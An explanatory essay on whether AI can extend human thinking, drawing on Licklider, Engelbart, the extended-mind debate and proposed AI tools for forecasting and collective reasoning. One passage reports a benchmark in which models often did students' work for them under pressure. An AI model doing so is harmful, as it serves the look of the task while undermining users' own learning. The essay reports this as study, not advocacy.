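# Cognitive flourishing: how far AI could extend human thinking, and what the hopeful case requires

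## What it would mean for human thinking to flourish with AI

Cognitive flourishing means that people reason better, think about more things, make finer judgments, and still reach their own conclusions. Some researchers and companies hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring this about for ordinary chatbot users as well as for scholars and enthusiasts. Others expect AI to weaken people's thinking or make it pointless.

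"Cognitive flourishing" has no single author and no agreed definition. Philosophers of education have used it for what schooling should aim at, while most writers on AI speak of "human flourishing" in general and treat thinking as one part of it. VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, take flourishing to be a state in which every aspect of a person's life is good, including their surroundings. They assess it in six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Thinking is not among the six, although they argue that nobody can flourish without it. A workshop of 80 experts in October 2025 addressed thinking more directly. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*, the participants settled on three dimensions, two of which concern the mind. One is whether people can hold true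 beliefs, think critically and make informed decisions. The other is whether AI supports their curiosity and skill or offers shortcuts around both.

### The four parts of the goal

A usable definition of cognitive flourishing has to be narrower than "a good life" and wider than "a high test score". The working definition has four parts, which are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a town is about to vote on building a flood wall, and one voter wants to think the decision through.

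Better reasoning means fewer errors and longer chains of argument. The voter notices that the cost estimate leaves out maintenance, and she can follow the steps from rainfall to river height to insurance premiums. Breadth means that she can understand more fields and viewpoints, including some hydrology, some municipal finance, and the position of the farmer downstream who will get the water that the wall keeps out. Refinement means finer distinctions and better judgement. She can tell a small risk from a poorly measured one, and she has a sense of which objections matter.

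Authorship means that a voter's conclusion is her own. This is the hardest part to define, because nobody thinks without help. A voter who learned everything from an engineer's pamphlet has still made up her own mind if she has weighed the reasons, could defend them to a neighbour, and would change her vote if they failed. *How AI is rewiring the human brain*, a post by an academic, uses the term "epistemic sovereignty" for the capacity to author knowledge independently, and argues that its erosion is a sign of diminished authorship, not diminished intelligence.

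A person can have some parts of flourishing without the others. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) retells a 2012 internet fable about a magic earring that whispers advice, always better than anything its wearer would have thought of. The wearer lives an unusually happy life, but after death the brain regions that handle higher decisions turn out to have withered. Every choice was good, but by the four-part definition the wearer did not flourish, because they had stopped reasoning and were no longer the author of anything.

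Authorship also includes deciding what counts as flourishing. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should actively support flourishing, but in a "user-authored" way, because a system that pushes its own picture of the good life becomes paternalistic. People still disagree about who may decide what good thinking is, and the disagreement has practical consequences wherever a company or school sets the rules.

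### Two reasons for valuing good thinking

Good thinking leads to good decisions. A voter who reasons well about a proposed flood wall is less likely to end up flooded, or paying for a wall that is useless. On this view, thinking is valuable as a means, like an accurate map.

The other reason goes back to Aristotle, who held that the ability to reason distinguishes human beings and that a good human life consists largely in exercising it well. Modern perfectionism keeps this idea, holding that developing human capacities is good in itself, so thinking well is part of a good life even when it changes no outcome. Philosophers draw a similar distinction about intellectual virtues, such as open-mindedness and care with evidence. Hazlett (2023) contrasts an account on which these virtues are qualities that lead to epistemic goods, such as knowledge, with one on which they are character traits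 that help their possessor flourish, and remarks that both have some claim to be called "Aristotelian".

For most of history, the two reasons for valuing thinking supported the same conduct, since a person who wanted good decisions had to do some thinking or find someone else who would. The reasons can conflict when a machine gives better advice than its user could work out alone. If thinking matters for the decisions it produces, the user should take the advice and has little reason to keep thinking about the subject at all. If thinking is good in itself, the user loses something by giving it up, even if every decision improves. VanderWeele and Teubner hold that reasoning both enables flourishing and is part of it. They cautiously conclude that many of AI's potential benefits are instrumental, while many of its threats affect things that are good in themselves. In *Can We Remain Human in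 the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele says that people who become weaker in their reasoning are flourishing less.

Someone who accepts only the first reason can refuse that step. On that view, weaker reasoning does harm when the machine is wrong, unavailable, or serving somebody else's interests. Those conditions are common enough to make a good deal of human skill worth keeping on practical grounds alone. The second reason doesn't require people to do every mental chore themselves. Few people would say that never doing long division makes a life worse, so a perfectionist still has to say which capacities matter.

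Neither reason is about satisfaction. In the MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of the 1,025 Americans surveyed reported that AI had influenced their life positively, and only about 4% negatively. That is good news about how people feel, but the wearer of the earring would also have answered positively. Self-assessment is an especially poor guide here. Pillay cites research in which people tended to be overconfident about the quality of their work with AI.

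Productivity also differs from cognitive flourishing, because it measures output regardless of whether people or machines did the thinking. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes judging AI's success by a "return on flourishing" as well as by financial return and productivity growth. But its idea of flourishing includes health, social trust and much else, so a country could score well even if its citizens reasoned no better than before.

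### Two students and one essay

Anna and Tom have the same week to write an essay on the causes of the First World War, and both use the same AI. Anna pastes in the question, asks for 1,500 words, changes a few phrases and hands in the result. Tom writes a draft, then asks the AI to find the weakest step in his argument, name evidence he has overlooked and argue the opposite case as well as it can. He rewrites the essay twice. Both essays get the same mark, and a teacher who sees only the essays can't tell how each student used the AI.

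Anna's use is automation, which means having a machine do a task instead of a person. Automation with AI is already common at work. The research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026, and one in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task. Tom's use is augmentation, which means using a tool to think or perform better than one would without it.

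Both students also used cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to something outside the head. The practice is very old, and New Scientist illustrates it with a shopping list. But people can now hand over more kinds of thinking. They already used notebooks for some remembering and calculators for some arithmetic, and a chatbot can also summarise, generate ideas and recommend a decision. Anna offloaded the argument, while Tom made the argument himself, offloaded the search for objections and then decided which objections were any good. We therefore learn little from hearing that someone "offloads to AI" unless we also know which part of the task they handed over.

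The mark on the essay measures assisted performance, or how well a person does a task while the AI is available. A month later the teacher sets a similar question in an exam hall with no devices, which measures unassisted performance, or how well the same person does after the AI has gone. Tom has practised building and repairing an argument, while Anna has practised reading one. VanderWeele and Teubner expect that students who routinely generate their essays will write less well themselves. It would be surprising if using Anna's method throughout school had no effect, but that is a prediction for experiments to check. One study can easily find large gains when it tests people with the AI while another finds losses when it tests them without it, and both results may be correct.

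Timing matters even while people still have access to the AI. Pillay describes an experiment in which researchers at the universities of Chicago and Toronto gave people a task that required document analysis and critical argument. Having AI from the start improved performance when time was too short but worsened it when time was sufficient, partly because participants remembered less, narrowed their thinking too soon and stuck to the model's first framing of the problem. People who turned to the AI later, after thinking the issue through, engaged more deeply with opposing views. Anna and Tom differ in much the same way, although the experiment used a single task and so could not measure the effects of either habit over years.

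### By default and by exception

Anyone with a chatbot can work the way Tom does. That isn't enough for the hopeful case, which is that ordinary users will become better thinkers by default, under ordinary products and incentives and without special effort or discipline. The alternative is a benefit by exception, which goes to those who already have the expertise or the inclination. Pillay reports the worry that experts, and people high in what psychologists call "need for cognition" (roughly, the enjoyment of thinking), may get a partner, while many others get a substitute. VanderWeele and Teubner advise users to ask themselves, at every use, how to keep their minds from weakening. That may be good advice, but a benefit that depends on people following it is a benefit by exception.

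A chatbot can answer Anna's request by writing the essay or by asking what she thinks, and the product's design does much to set the default. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, using another model as the judge. On learning and skill development, the models showed the desired behaviour, such as guiding a student towards her own solution, in 45.9% of tests. They avoided the harmful behaviour, such as completing the work without teaching anything, in 16.3%. Both figures were the lowest of the 14 areas tested. In one scenario, models did the data analysis and interpretation for a university student writing a psychology paper. The models also suggested small steps for users to try alone less often with teenagers than with adults.

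The second figure, 16.3%, describes roughly what Anna gets when she asks for her essay, because many of the tests for harm put the model under pressure from a user who issues orders or wants a direct answer. It does not measure how many students lose a skill. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is decent but leaves room for error. Still, the tests show how the models behave when nobody has told them to act as a tutor, and that default behaviour favours Anna's method.

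### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

The leading AI systems now write prose and software, analyse data and search through documents, and they increasingly work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities, spoke of a coming "renaissance of creativity and discovery", and reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots and roughly one in four do so daily. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The surveys asked different questions, and their figures do not match exactly. Most people worldwide do not yet use generative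 AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of working-age people used it in the first quarter of the year, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports rates of 27.5% in developed countries and 15.4% in developing ones.

### Five views and five questions

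Three views support the hope that human thinking can flourish with AI. On the augmentation view, AI is a tool that can help a person think further than they could alone. Some people who hold this view also accept the extended mind thesis, that a well-used tool can be part of the mind. People who hold the collective view expect AI to help whole societies reason and decide well. The enhancement view is the most ambitious because it concerns how far human minds could extend beyond their present limits.

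The other two views are more doubtful. According to the erosion view, people lose the thinking skills they do not practise, and AI removes the practice. On the displacement view, human thinking will stop mattering even if people keep their skills, because machines will do it better.

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, all of them at least partly open to evidence:

1. Do people think better or worse after working with AI?
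2. Do people add anything to the result once the machines are stronger than they are?
3. Can people understand what machines discover?
4. Does AI widen or narrow the range of what a society thinks?
5. What kind of thinking do companies, schools and governments produce by default, given the incentives they have?

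## The augmentation view: AI as an instrument for thinking

People who hold the augmentation view see AI as the next in a line of instruments for thinking, after writing, mathematical notation and the computer. Plato worried about what writing would do to memory, but few people now believe that literacy made humanity think worse. Two Americans set out the main arguments for the augmentation view in the early 1960s, when a programmer might wait days for a computer's answer.

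### What Licklider did all day

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider describes a log he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 to see how he spent his working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, which meant searching, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two of them defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable, after which he saw what he needed in a few seconds.

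One man's log of his own work is weak evidence, as he admitted. But he also noticed that he had been choosing which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible, and this matters more to the argument than the 85% figure. If people choose their questions partly to avoid drudgery, a machine that removed it would change what they think about as well as save them time.

The computers of Licklider's day solved problems that people had already fully formulated. He hoped computers would also help formulate problems, through trial and error in which the machine exposed flaws in a person's reasoning. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Machines would turn the hypotheses into models, test the models against data and do the routine work between decisions. He called this symbiosis, after the fig tree and the insect that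 pollinates it, which cannot live without each other.

He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things in the end, and guessed that the period of working together might last 10 years or 500. One of the founding texts of the augmentation view therefore treats augmentation as a temporary stage, though he thought it would be the most creative stage in human history.

### Engelbart's pencil and brick

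Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, asked what a better tool improves. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) treats a trained person and everything that person thinks with as a single unit. Engelbart called this unit the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology, in which he is trained. Artefacts include pencils and computers. Language covers the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for them. Methodology covers procedures and strategies, and training is whatever makes a person good at using the other three.

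The unit is so large because a change in one part lets people rebuild the others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy any line from an old draft into a new one. He expected it to do more than save typing. A writer who can rearrange text easily can start by writing down her thoughts in any order. She can then manage a more complicated argument and keep files that would once have been too much trouble to maintain. A small improvement low in the hierarchy of her abilities makes new abilities possible higher up, and these in turn use low-level skills that were of no use before.

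He also tried the reverse and tied a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, the letters had to be larger when he hurried, and his arm soon tired. He suggested that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept different records and written fewer long arguments. The demonstration illustrated, but did not prove, his hypothesis that how people handle symbols outside the head affects both their language and their capacity for intellectual work.

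Engelbart accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" but said that it implied no increase in native intelligence, because the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. His claim is about how well a person performs with the artefacts, and it leaves open how the person would do without them.

### Why numerals are more than shorthand

Multiplication shows how a tool can change the person as well. In notes on Engelbart's report, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2015) remarks that multiplying 427 by 784 is hard for an unaided human and easy with paper and pencil. The ease also depends on the numerals a person has learned. Someone with the same pencil who knows only Roman numerals would have to multiply CDXXVII by DCCLXXXIV, which is harder.

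Arabic numerals split the problem into steps that a child can manage:

- 427 × 4 = 1,708
- 427 × 80 = 34,160
- 427 × 700 = 298,900
- Total: 334,768

This works because a digit's position determines its value. The 7 in 784 means seven hundreds, so multiplying by it is the same as multiplying by 7 and adding two zeros. Anyone who knows the products of the ten digits can multiply numbers of any length. Nielsen's harder example, 721,269,127 × 422,599,421, takes more steps but uses the same method. Roman numerals work well for adding (XXII and XI make XXXIII), but multiplying with them requires separate rules for pairs such as V times X and X times L. The writer also has to watch for a C that means "subtract a hundred", as in CD. The Romans calculated on counting boards and used numerals mainly to record the results.

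Besides saving effort, the notation changes thinking when it leads people to ideas they weren't looking for. If each place to the left is worth ten times more, places to the right could be worth ten times less, which gives decimals. If 427 is 4 × 10² + 2 × 10 + 7, replacing ten with two can lead to binary arithmetic, and replacing it with an unknown *x* gives a polynomial. People who have absorbed the notation think this way without paper. They see at once that a three-digit whole number is bigger than a two-digit one. Roman numerals can't be compared by length in this way, because 88 takes eight symbols (LXXXVIII) and 100 takes one (C).

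The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* classes Arabic numerals and the abacus as "complementary" artefacts, meaning that people can internalise them and then think better even without them. A pocket calculator also gives the right answer, but its owner is no better at multiplying afterwards. Much of the hope that AI will improve people's unassisted thinking depends on whether it can be more like the numerals than the calculator.

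### Can AI supply new things to think with?

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, argue that AI can extend human thinking. They distinguish outsourcing, in which a person asks a computer for an answer, from a deeper use in which the computer changes the operations and representations that people think with. For example, a practised Photoshop user can think of applying the clone stamp to a particular layer, a thought nobody could have had before such programs existed.

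Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. An image of one letter, 64 pixels square, contains 4,096 values. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can produce the image from only 40 numbers, so every font becomes a short list of numbers on which one can do arithmetic. To make a font bolder, the tool calculates

new font = old font + *a* × (average of bold fonts − average of ordinary fonts),

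where each "font" stands for its 40 numbers and *a* sets how much bolder the result should be. Users choose the examples on each side, so they can also build a control for serifs, or for some quality that has no name yet.

When the network makes a capital A bolder, it lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, much as in professionally designed fonts. This keeps the hole in the middle open and the letter legible, whereas a program that simply adds pixels around the edges soon fills the hole. A novice can use the network to explore designs that would not have occurred to her, and may come to think of letters in terms of the changes the network makes.

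Carter and Nielsen did not test whether users of the tool came to think differently about type. The principle about the hole remains implicit in the network, and somebody could move the slider for years without learning it. They acknowledged this and hoped for interfaces that would make such principles explicit. They also warned that a tool can pass on mistakes. In some models of faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because the women in the training pictures smiled more often than the men.

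Go players have learned from what an AI discovered. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, who led the work on Google DeepMind's Go programs, recalls that AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard opening sequences that human players use, known as joseki, and then found variations that humans did not know. According to Silver, players studied these variations, which became the norm in top competition. Professionals compete without a computer, so their unassisted thinking has changed. But these players are an exception, because they study the game for a living.

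A chatbot resembles the numerals less than either example does. Carter and Nielsen observe that powerful new representations tend to look strange at first. In 1948, for example, the physicist Richard Feynman baffled his colleagues with diagrams that many of them later adopted. A chatbot's interface is conversation, which is already familiar to its users. It gives them access to many existing ideas, but no new notation in which to think.

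### Otto's notebook

A numeral system helps because it ends up in the head, but some philosophers think a tool can be part of a person's mind while staying outside the head. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) use the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise have to work out in their heads. If a brain implant did the same job, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to judge the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

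The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this argument, which concerns mental processing, from a more contentious one about beliefs. For beliefs, Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga and Otto, who both want to see an exhibition in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks the address up. Inga believed the address before she recalled it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto, they argue, believed it before he looked. Four features make his case convincing:

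- **Constancy:** he rarely acts without the notebook when it would be relevant.
- **Access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Trust:** he automatically endorses what he reads there.
- **Past endorsement:** he once consciously accepted the information, which is why it is in the notebook.

They were unsure whether past endorsement is strictly necessary.

Critics reply that a close connection to a mind does not make something part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces that dispute back to the earliest responses. It argues that even if an AI only supports a person's reasoning and is not part of their mind, anyone who disrupts that support needs a good justification.

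The dispute affects how we interpret a test of unassisted performance. If the thesis is right, taking away Otto's notebook is like damaging his memory, and an exam without devices tests a student who is missing part of their mind. If it is wrong, the exam shows what the student can really do. Either way, the external part is easier to lose. Andy Clark himself worries about power cuts and cyberattacks, as Frankel (2025) reports in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*.

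### Whether a chatbot qualifies

For heavy users, a chatbot on a phone comes close to meeting the conditions of constancy and access. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, but more people fit that description now.

The trust condition is harder to meet. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, whereas a language model can be confidently wrong and its users ought to check it. They conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Awkwardly, careless users meet this condition best. Anna, who handed in the AI's essay, trusts it as Otto trusts his notebook, but Tom, who argued with it, does not.

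A chatbot more plainly fails the condition of past endorsement, because it produces reasons as well as storing them. If Otto asks one whether the exhibition is worth seeing, it might give him three arguments for going that he has never accepted or even seen before. It is as if his notebook had written new entries overnight. People may be poor at noticing entries they didn't write. In a 2019 University of Waterloo study that Frankel describes, volunteers typed out a list of words as a memory aid, and the researchers secretly added one. The volunteers were highly confident that the extra word had been on the original list.

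A writer who accepts a sentence suggested by an AI has partly formed her intention and partly received it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for this kind of cognition in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*. It lies between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended cognition, in which outside resources carry out part of the process.

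The Tetris argument gives a more favourable answer, since it requires no stored beliefs. Composing an argument is thinking when a brain does it. But Clark and Chalmers had in mind a two-way interaction, in which person and object together govern what happens. Tom's exchange of drafts and objections fits that description much better than Anna's single request. The most defensible reading is that a chatbot can be part of a person's thinking, but its statements become her beliefs only once she has considered and accepted them.

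Clark reaches a compatible position by another route. In his 2025 article *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he applies the thesis to generative AI and, as Adhikari (2026) recounts in *Doom Researching*, calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", roughly the habit of being careful about what one lets into one's thinking. He told Frankel that people should treat AI like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails". That is sensible advice, but nobody treats their own memory that way, so a user who follows it gives up the trust that made Otto's notebook part of his mind.

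Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a machine could also have an extended mind. They connected a language model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications and concluded that the store had not become part of the model's cognition. Their conclusion does not settle whether AI can become part of a human user's cognition.

Margondai and colleagues prefer an older term, "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019. A tool can be an extender even if its user doesn't automatically trust it. Extenders also present dangers that a notebook hardly does: users' own abilities may weaken, they may become dependent on the tool, and someone may manipulate them through it.

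### Tools that object

If good use means checking and arguing, designers could build both into their tools. Researchers who work on "tools for thought" aim to do this. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Yokohama for people who study AI's effects on thinking and people who design AI tools. Their goal was to both protect and augment human thought.

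One approach is to change the order of work. The researcher Michael Gerlich gave Frankel the example of a student writing an essay on how the French Revolution harmed society. He suggested that she ask the AI for facts about this and other revolutions rather than a list of harms, look for the harms herself, form an interpretation, and only then ask the AI for gaps and counter-arguments. This order is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to lean on whatever information comes first. A program could enforce it by withholding comments until the student has written something. It could then mark the weakest step in her argument without fixing it.

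Another approach is to make users turn answers into something of their own. Adhikari uses "doom researching" for the habit of asking an AI for one more explanation or comparison without reaching a decision or finishing a piece of work, while the user's feeling of knowing grows faster than their knowledge. He proposes that tools require users to verify sources, explain ideas in their own words, keep to a time limit and produce something at the end. He predicts that this would narrow the gap between what people think they know and what they actually know, and he outlines an experiment comparing structured use, unstructured use and no AI. His paper reports no results, so for now the remedy is a reasonable guess.

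Drawing tools offer a third model, in which the person guides the program's output. Carter and Nielsen describe a program, trained on 50,000 pictures of shoes, that lets a user sketch a sole or an outline and fills in a plausible matching shoe. The user can then change a line and see how the shoe changes. This gives her practice in thinking about heels and proportions, which a finished picture would not.

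Even an AI that only raises objections has some influence over the conclusion, because it selects the objections. A student who answers all five it raises may not look for a sixth. People also rarely adopt these methods on their own. Gerlich told Frankel that most volunteers in his study, including people proud of their critical thinking, handed the work straight to the AI when they had no guidance.

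### Who does the judging

Critics of the analogy with writing say that earlier tools left judgement to the user and AI does not. A writer with pen and paper, for example, still organises the work. Margondai and colleagues say that older tools took over storage and calculation, while generative systems take over the composition of thought. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* similarly distinguishes technologies that retrieve and compute from those that also reason and help to decide. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, hold that language models come closer than any previous technology to taking part in forming intentions.

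This objection also counts against the founding texts. Licklider reserved hypotheses, criteria and evaluation for people, but a chatbot will now offer all three on request. His partnership also relied on differences between the partners, with computers being fast, accurate and single-minded and people being slow, error-prone and flexible. The later paper *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* also attributes much of the value of outside resources to their differences from the brain. A machine that writes the kind of paragraph its user would have written can more easily take the user's place.

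Defenders can fairly reply that the old division was never so clean, since Licklider already expected computers to suggest courses of action and noted that the American air-defence system SAGE did so. They can add that people have always taken ready-made reasons from teachers, pamphlets and friends, and have not stopped thinking. And when a tool takes over one kind of judgement, it can make room for another. A designer who no longer places the crossbar of the A, for example, still decides how heavy the page should look. Margondai and colleagues regard the supposed break with earlier tools as a hypothesis with early and limited support, and cite reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' skills.

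The reply shows that AI need not take judgement away, but not that ordinary users will keep it. People often gain the knowledge they need for a higher kind of judgement by practising the lower kind. Licklider could read his finished graphs in seconds, presumably because he had spent years with such material. Somebody who starts from finished graphs may not see what he saw. Engelbart included training in his system, but he meant training to use the tools, and a person can become very good at using a chatbot without learning to read a graph.

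## The collective view: AI to help societies reason and decide well

People who hold the collective view want AI to improve how groups work out whom to believe, what is likely to happen and what they can agree on. A voter can think carefully about a proposed flood wall and her town can still make a bad decision, perhaps because she has to rely on an engineer whose past predictions nobody has checked, or because nobody has proposed a compromise that most of her neighbours might accept.

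### Why some people think it is urgent

Much of the case for using AI to improve collective reasoning comes from people who study the long-term future. They expect governments and companies to make decisions about advanced AI, such as how much control to hand over to machines, that later generations may be unable to undo. Better collective reasoning would therefore be much more valuable before those decisions than after them.

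Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that humanity is ready for it. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) compares AI development to landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock to find out whether there is air. People might survive, but through luck rather than wisdom.

In the October 2025 talk *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the chief executive of Elicit, a company whose software helps people search and interpret scientific papers, suggests that once AI speeds up AI research, people might have only 6 to 12 months before superintelligence arrives. Nobody could invent, test and spread new ways of making decisions in that time, so the tools would have to be in use already. If AI advances more slowly, better collective reasoning is still useful, but there is less reason to put it ahead of other work.

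Another argument for using AI to help societies reason well does not depend on a deadline. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* compares five families of proposals for a good world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The proposals conflict over who should hold power and whether to settle on final goals, but nearly all would benefit from better tools for reasoning and coordination. People who disagree about which future to aim for could therefore still agree to build these tools.

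### Two accounts of what better thinking is for

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophes it could not recover from, then take its time to work out what kind of future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. The reason for waiting is moral uncertainty. People a century ago were sure of some things that now seem monstrous, and we have no guarantee of doing better. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society that is well placed to reach a very good future but has not yet decided which one. On this account, people need to reason well together both to discover their goals and to achieve them.

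The proposal contains a circularity that *Mapping Positive Visions* calls its central paradox. Making humanity safe would probably require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, AI and space settlement, but the long reflection is supposed to consider those decisions before anyone makes them. It is also unclear who could declare the reflection finished.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he wants the diamond he believes is inside, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would give him box B. "Extrapolated" means that the AI would apply the same idea to everyone, working out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. "Coherent" means that it would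 act only where these wishes agree.

The design is cautious. It requires strong agreement for the AI to act and less agreement to stop it from acting, and if people's wishes do not converge, the process should visibly fail. Yudkowsky also meant it as a way of deciding what to do next, not as a final answer. Critics ask whose wishes would count, and how anyone could check that the AI's extrapolation matched what people would have concluded.

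In a long reflection, people deliberate, perhaps with AI's help, whereas coherent extrapolated volition gives most of the thinking to a machine. The machine might predict people's conclusions correctly, but they would not have reached those conclusions themselves and might reason no better than before. Somebody who values cognitive flourishing for its own sake therefore has more reason to want the long reflection. Yudkowsky's phrase is still useful for testing a more modest tool, by asking whether it moves people towards what they would believe if they knew more.

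### Building tools for human reasoning

A small programme of work on such tools is called "AI for human reasoning". The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks in 2025 and offered participants stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to start building them. Elicit's chief executive divides the projects into those that "raise the floor", by improving reasoning across society, and those that "raise the ceiling", by helping people understand more than anyone does now. He thinks developers can build many of them with today's AI.

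Forethought's series describes 19 possible tools. One would prepare a briefing before each important decision, and another would warn users when they are about to do something they might regret. Others would negotiate on people's behalf or settle their disputes.

Forethought accepts that most people will not go looking for tools like these. It suggests building them into platforms that people already use, or giving them to experts whose work reaches everyone else. Many people benefit from weather forecasts without looking at the satellite data behind them. Either approach could bring better information to ordinary users by default, but it would not necessarily make them better thinkers, because someone can rely on a good forecast without understanding it.

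### From a public claim to a vote

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics, meaning how groups come to know things, includes a tool that would score public figures on their reliability. Applied to a councillor who supports the flood wall, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The system collects the councillor's past public statements.
2. It picks out specific claims, dates them and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
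3. A language model compares the facts with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the councillor did and when.
4. The system combines the results into a separate rating for each kind of claim, and lets readers inspect the evidence and change the method.

The voter might learn that the councillor is accurate about engineering but usually underestimates costs. She could then take his account of the river seriously and ask for a second opinion on the budget.

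Many public claims are too vague to mark true or false. Forethought suggests scoring such claims by averaging over the plausible readings. Suppose the councillor once said that a new bridge would "soon pay for itself", and it did so after 15 years. If the system gives 60% weight to the reading "within 10 years", which was false, and 40% to "within 20 years", which was true, the claim scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. But someone has to choose the weights, and the councillor's opponents would choose different ones.

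Forethought expects assessing one person's record to cost between a few cents and several hundred dollars. It thinks the bigger obstacles are getting people to care enough to use the tool, earning their trust and avoiding lawsuits from people with low scores. Politicians might also learn to say only safe and boring things, which Forethought considers easier to solve, for example by tracking who makes interesting claims. It expects most of the benefit to come from people changing their behaviour because they know someone is keeping score. In a "high-honesty equilibrium", lying is rare enough that people notice and punish it, which gives everyone a reason to be honest, whereas a liar risks little in a society where everyone lies. Cheap checking might move a society from widespread lying to high honesty, although no one has yet tested this on a whole society.

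### From a question to a forecast

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness proposes "ambient superforecasting", which would make a good forecast as easy to get as a web search. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. If the voter asks whether the town needs a wall, the system must first turn her question into one that events can settle, such as "Will the river rise above six metres at the bridge in the next 20 years?" It then estimates the probability from a reference class, such as floods on similar rivers, and adjusts for local evidence such as new building upstream. Finally, it gives her the probability and explains how the question it answered differs from the one she asked.

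A small error in the probability can reverse the decision. Suppose a flood would do $50 million of damage and a wall that prevents it costs $12 million. If the chance of a flood is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The expected damage is then about $17 million, so the wall is worth building. At 1% a year, the chance over 20 years is 18% and the expected damage is $9 million, which is less than the cost of the wall. (This ignores interest and the possibility of a second flood.)

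The forecasts therefore need to be calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Developers can measure forecasting skill once the outcomes are known. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Training a system on such scores can improve its forecasts.

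Forethought judges that AI forecasters are already comparable to strong human ones, but inconsistently calibrated. They also tend not to detect when a question is unlike their training data. This weakness is especially serious for the collective view, because decisions about advanced AI have few precedents and so no good reference class. Forethought adds that people who trust the forecasts too much could decide badly, and that whoever can afford the most computing power might use better foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

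### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

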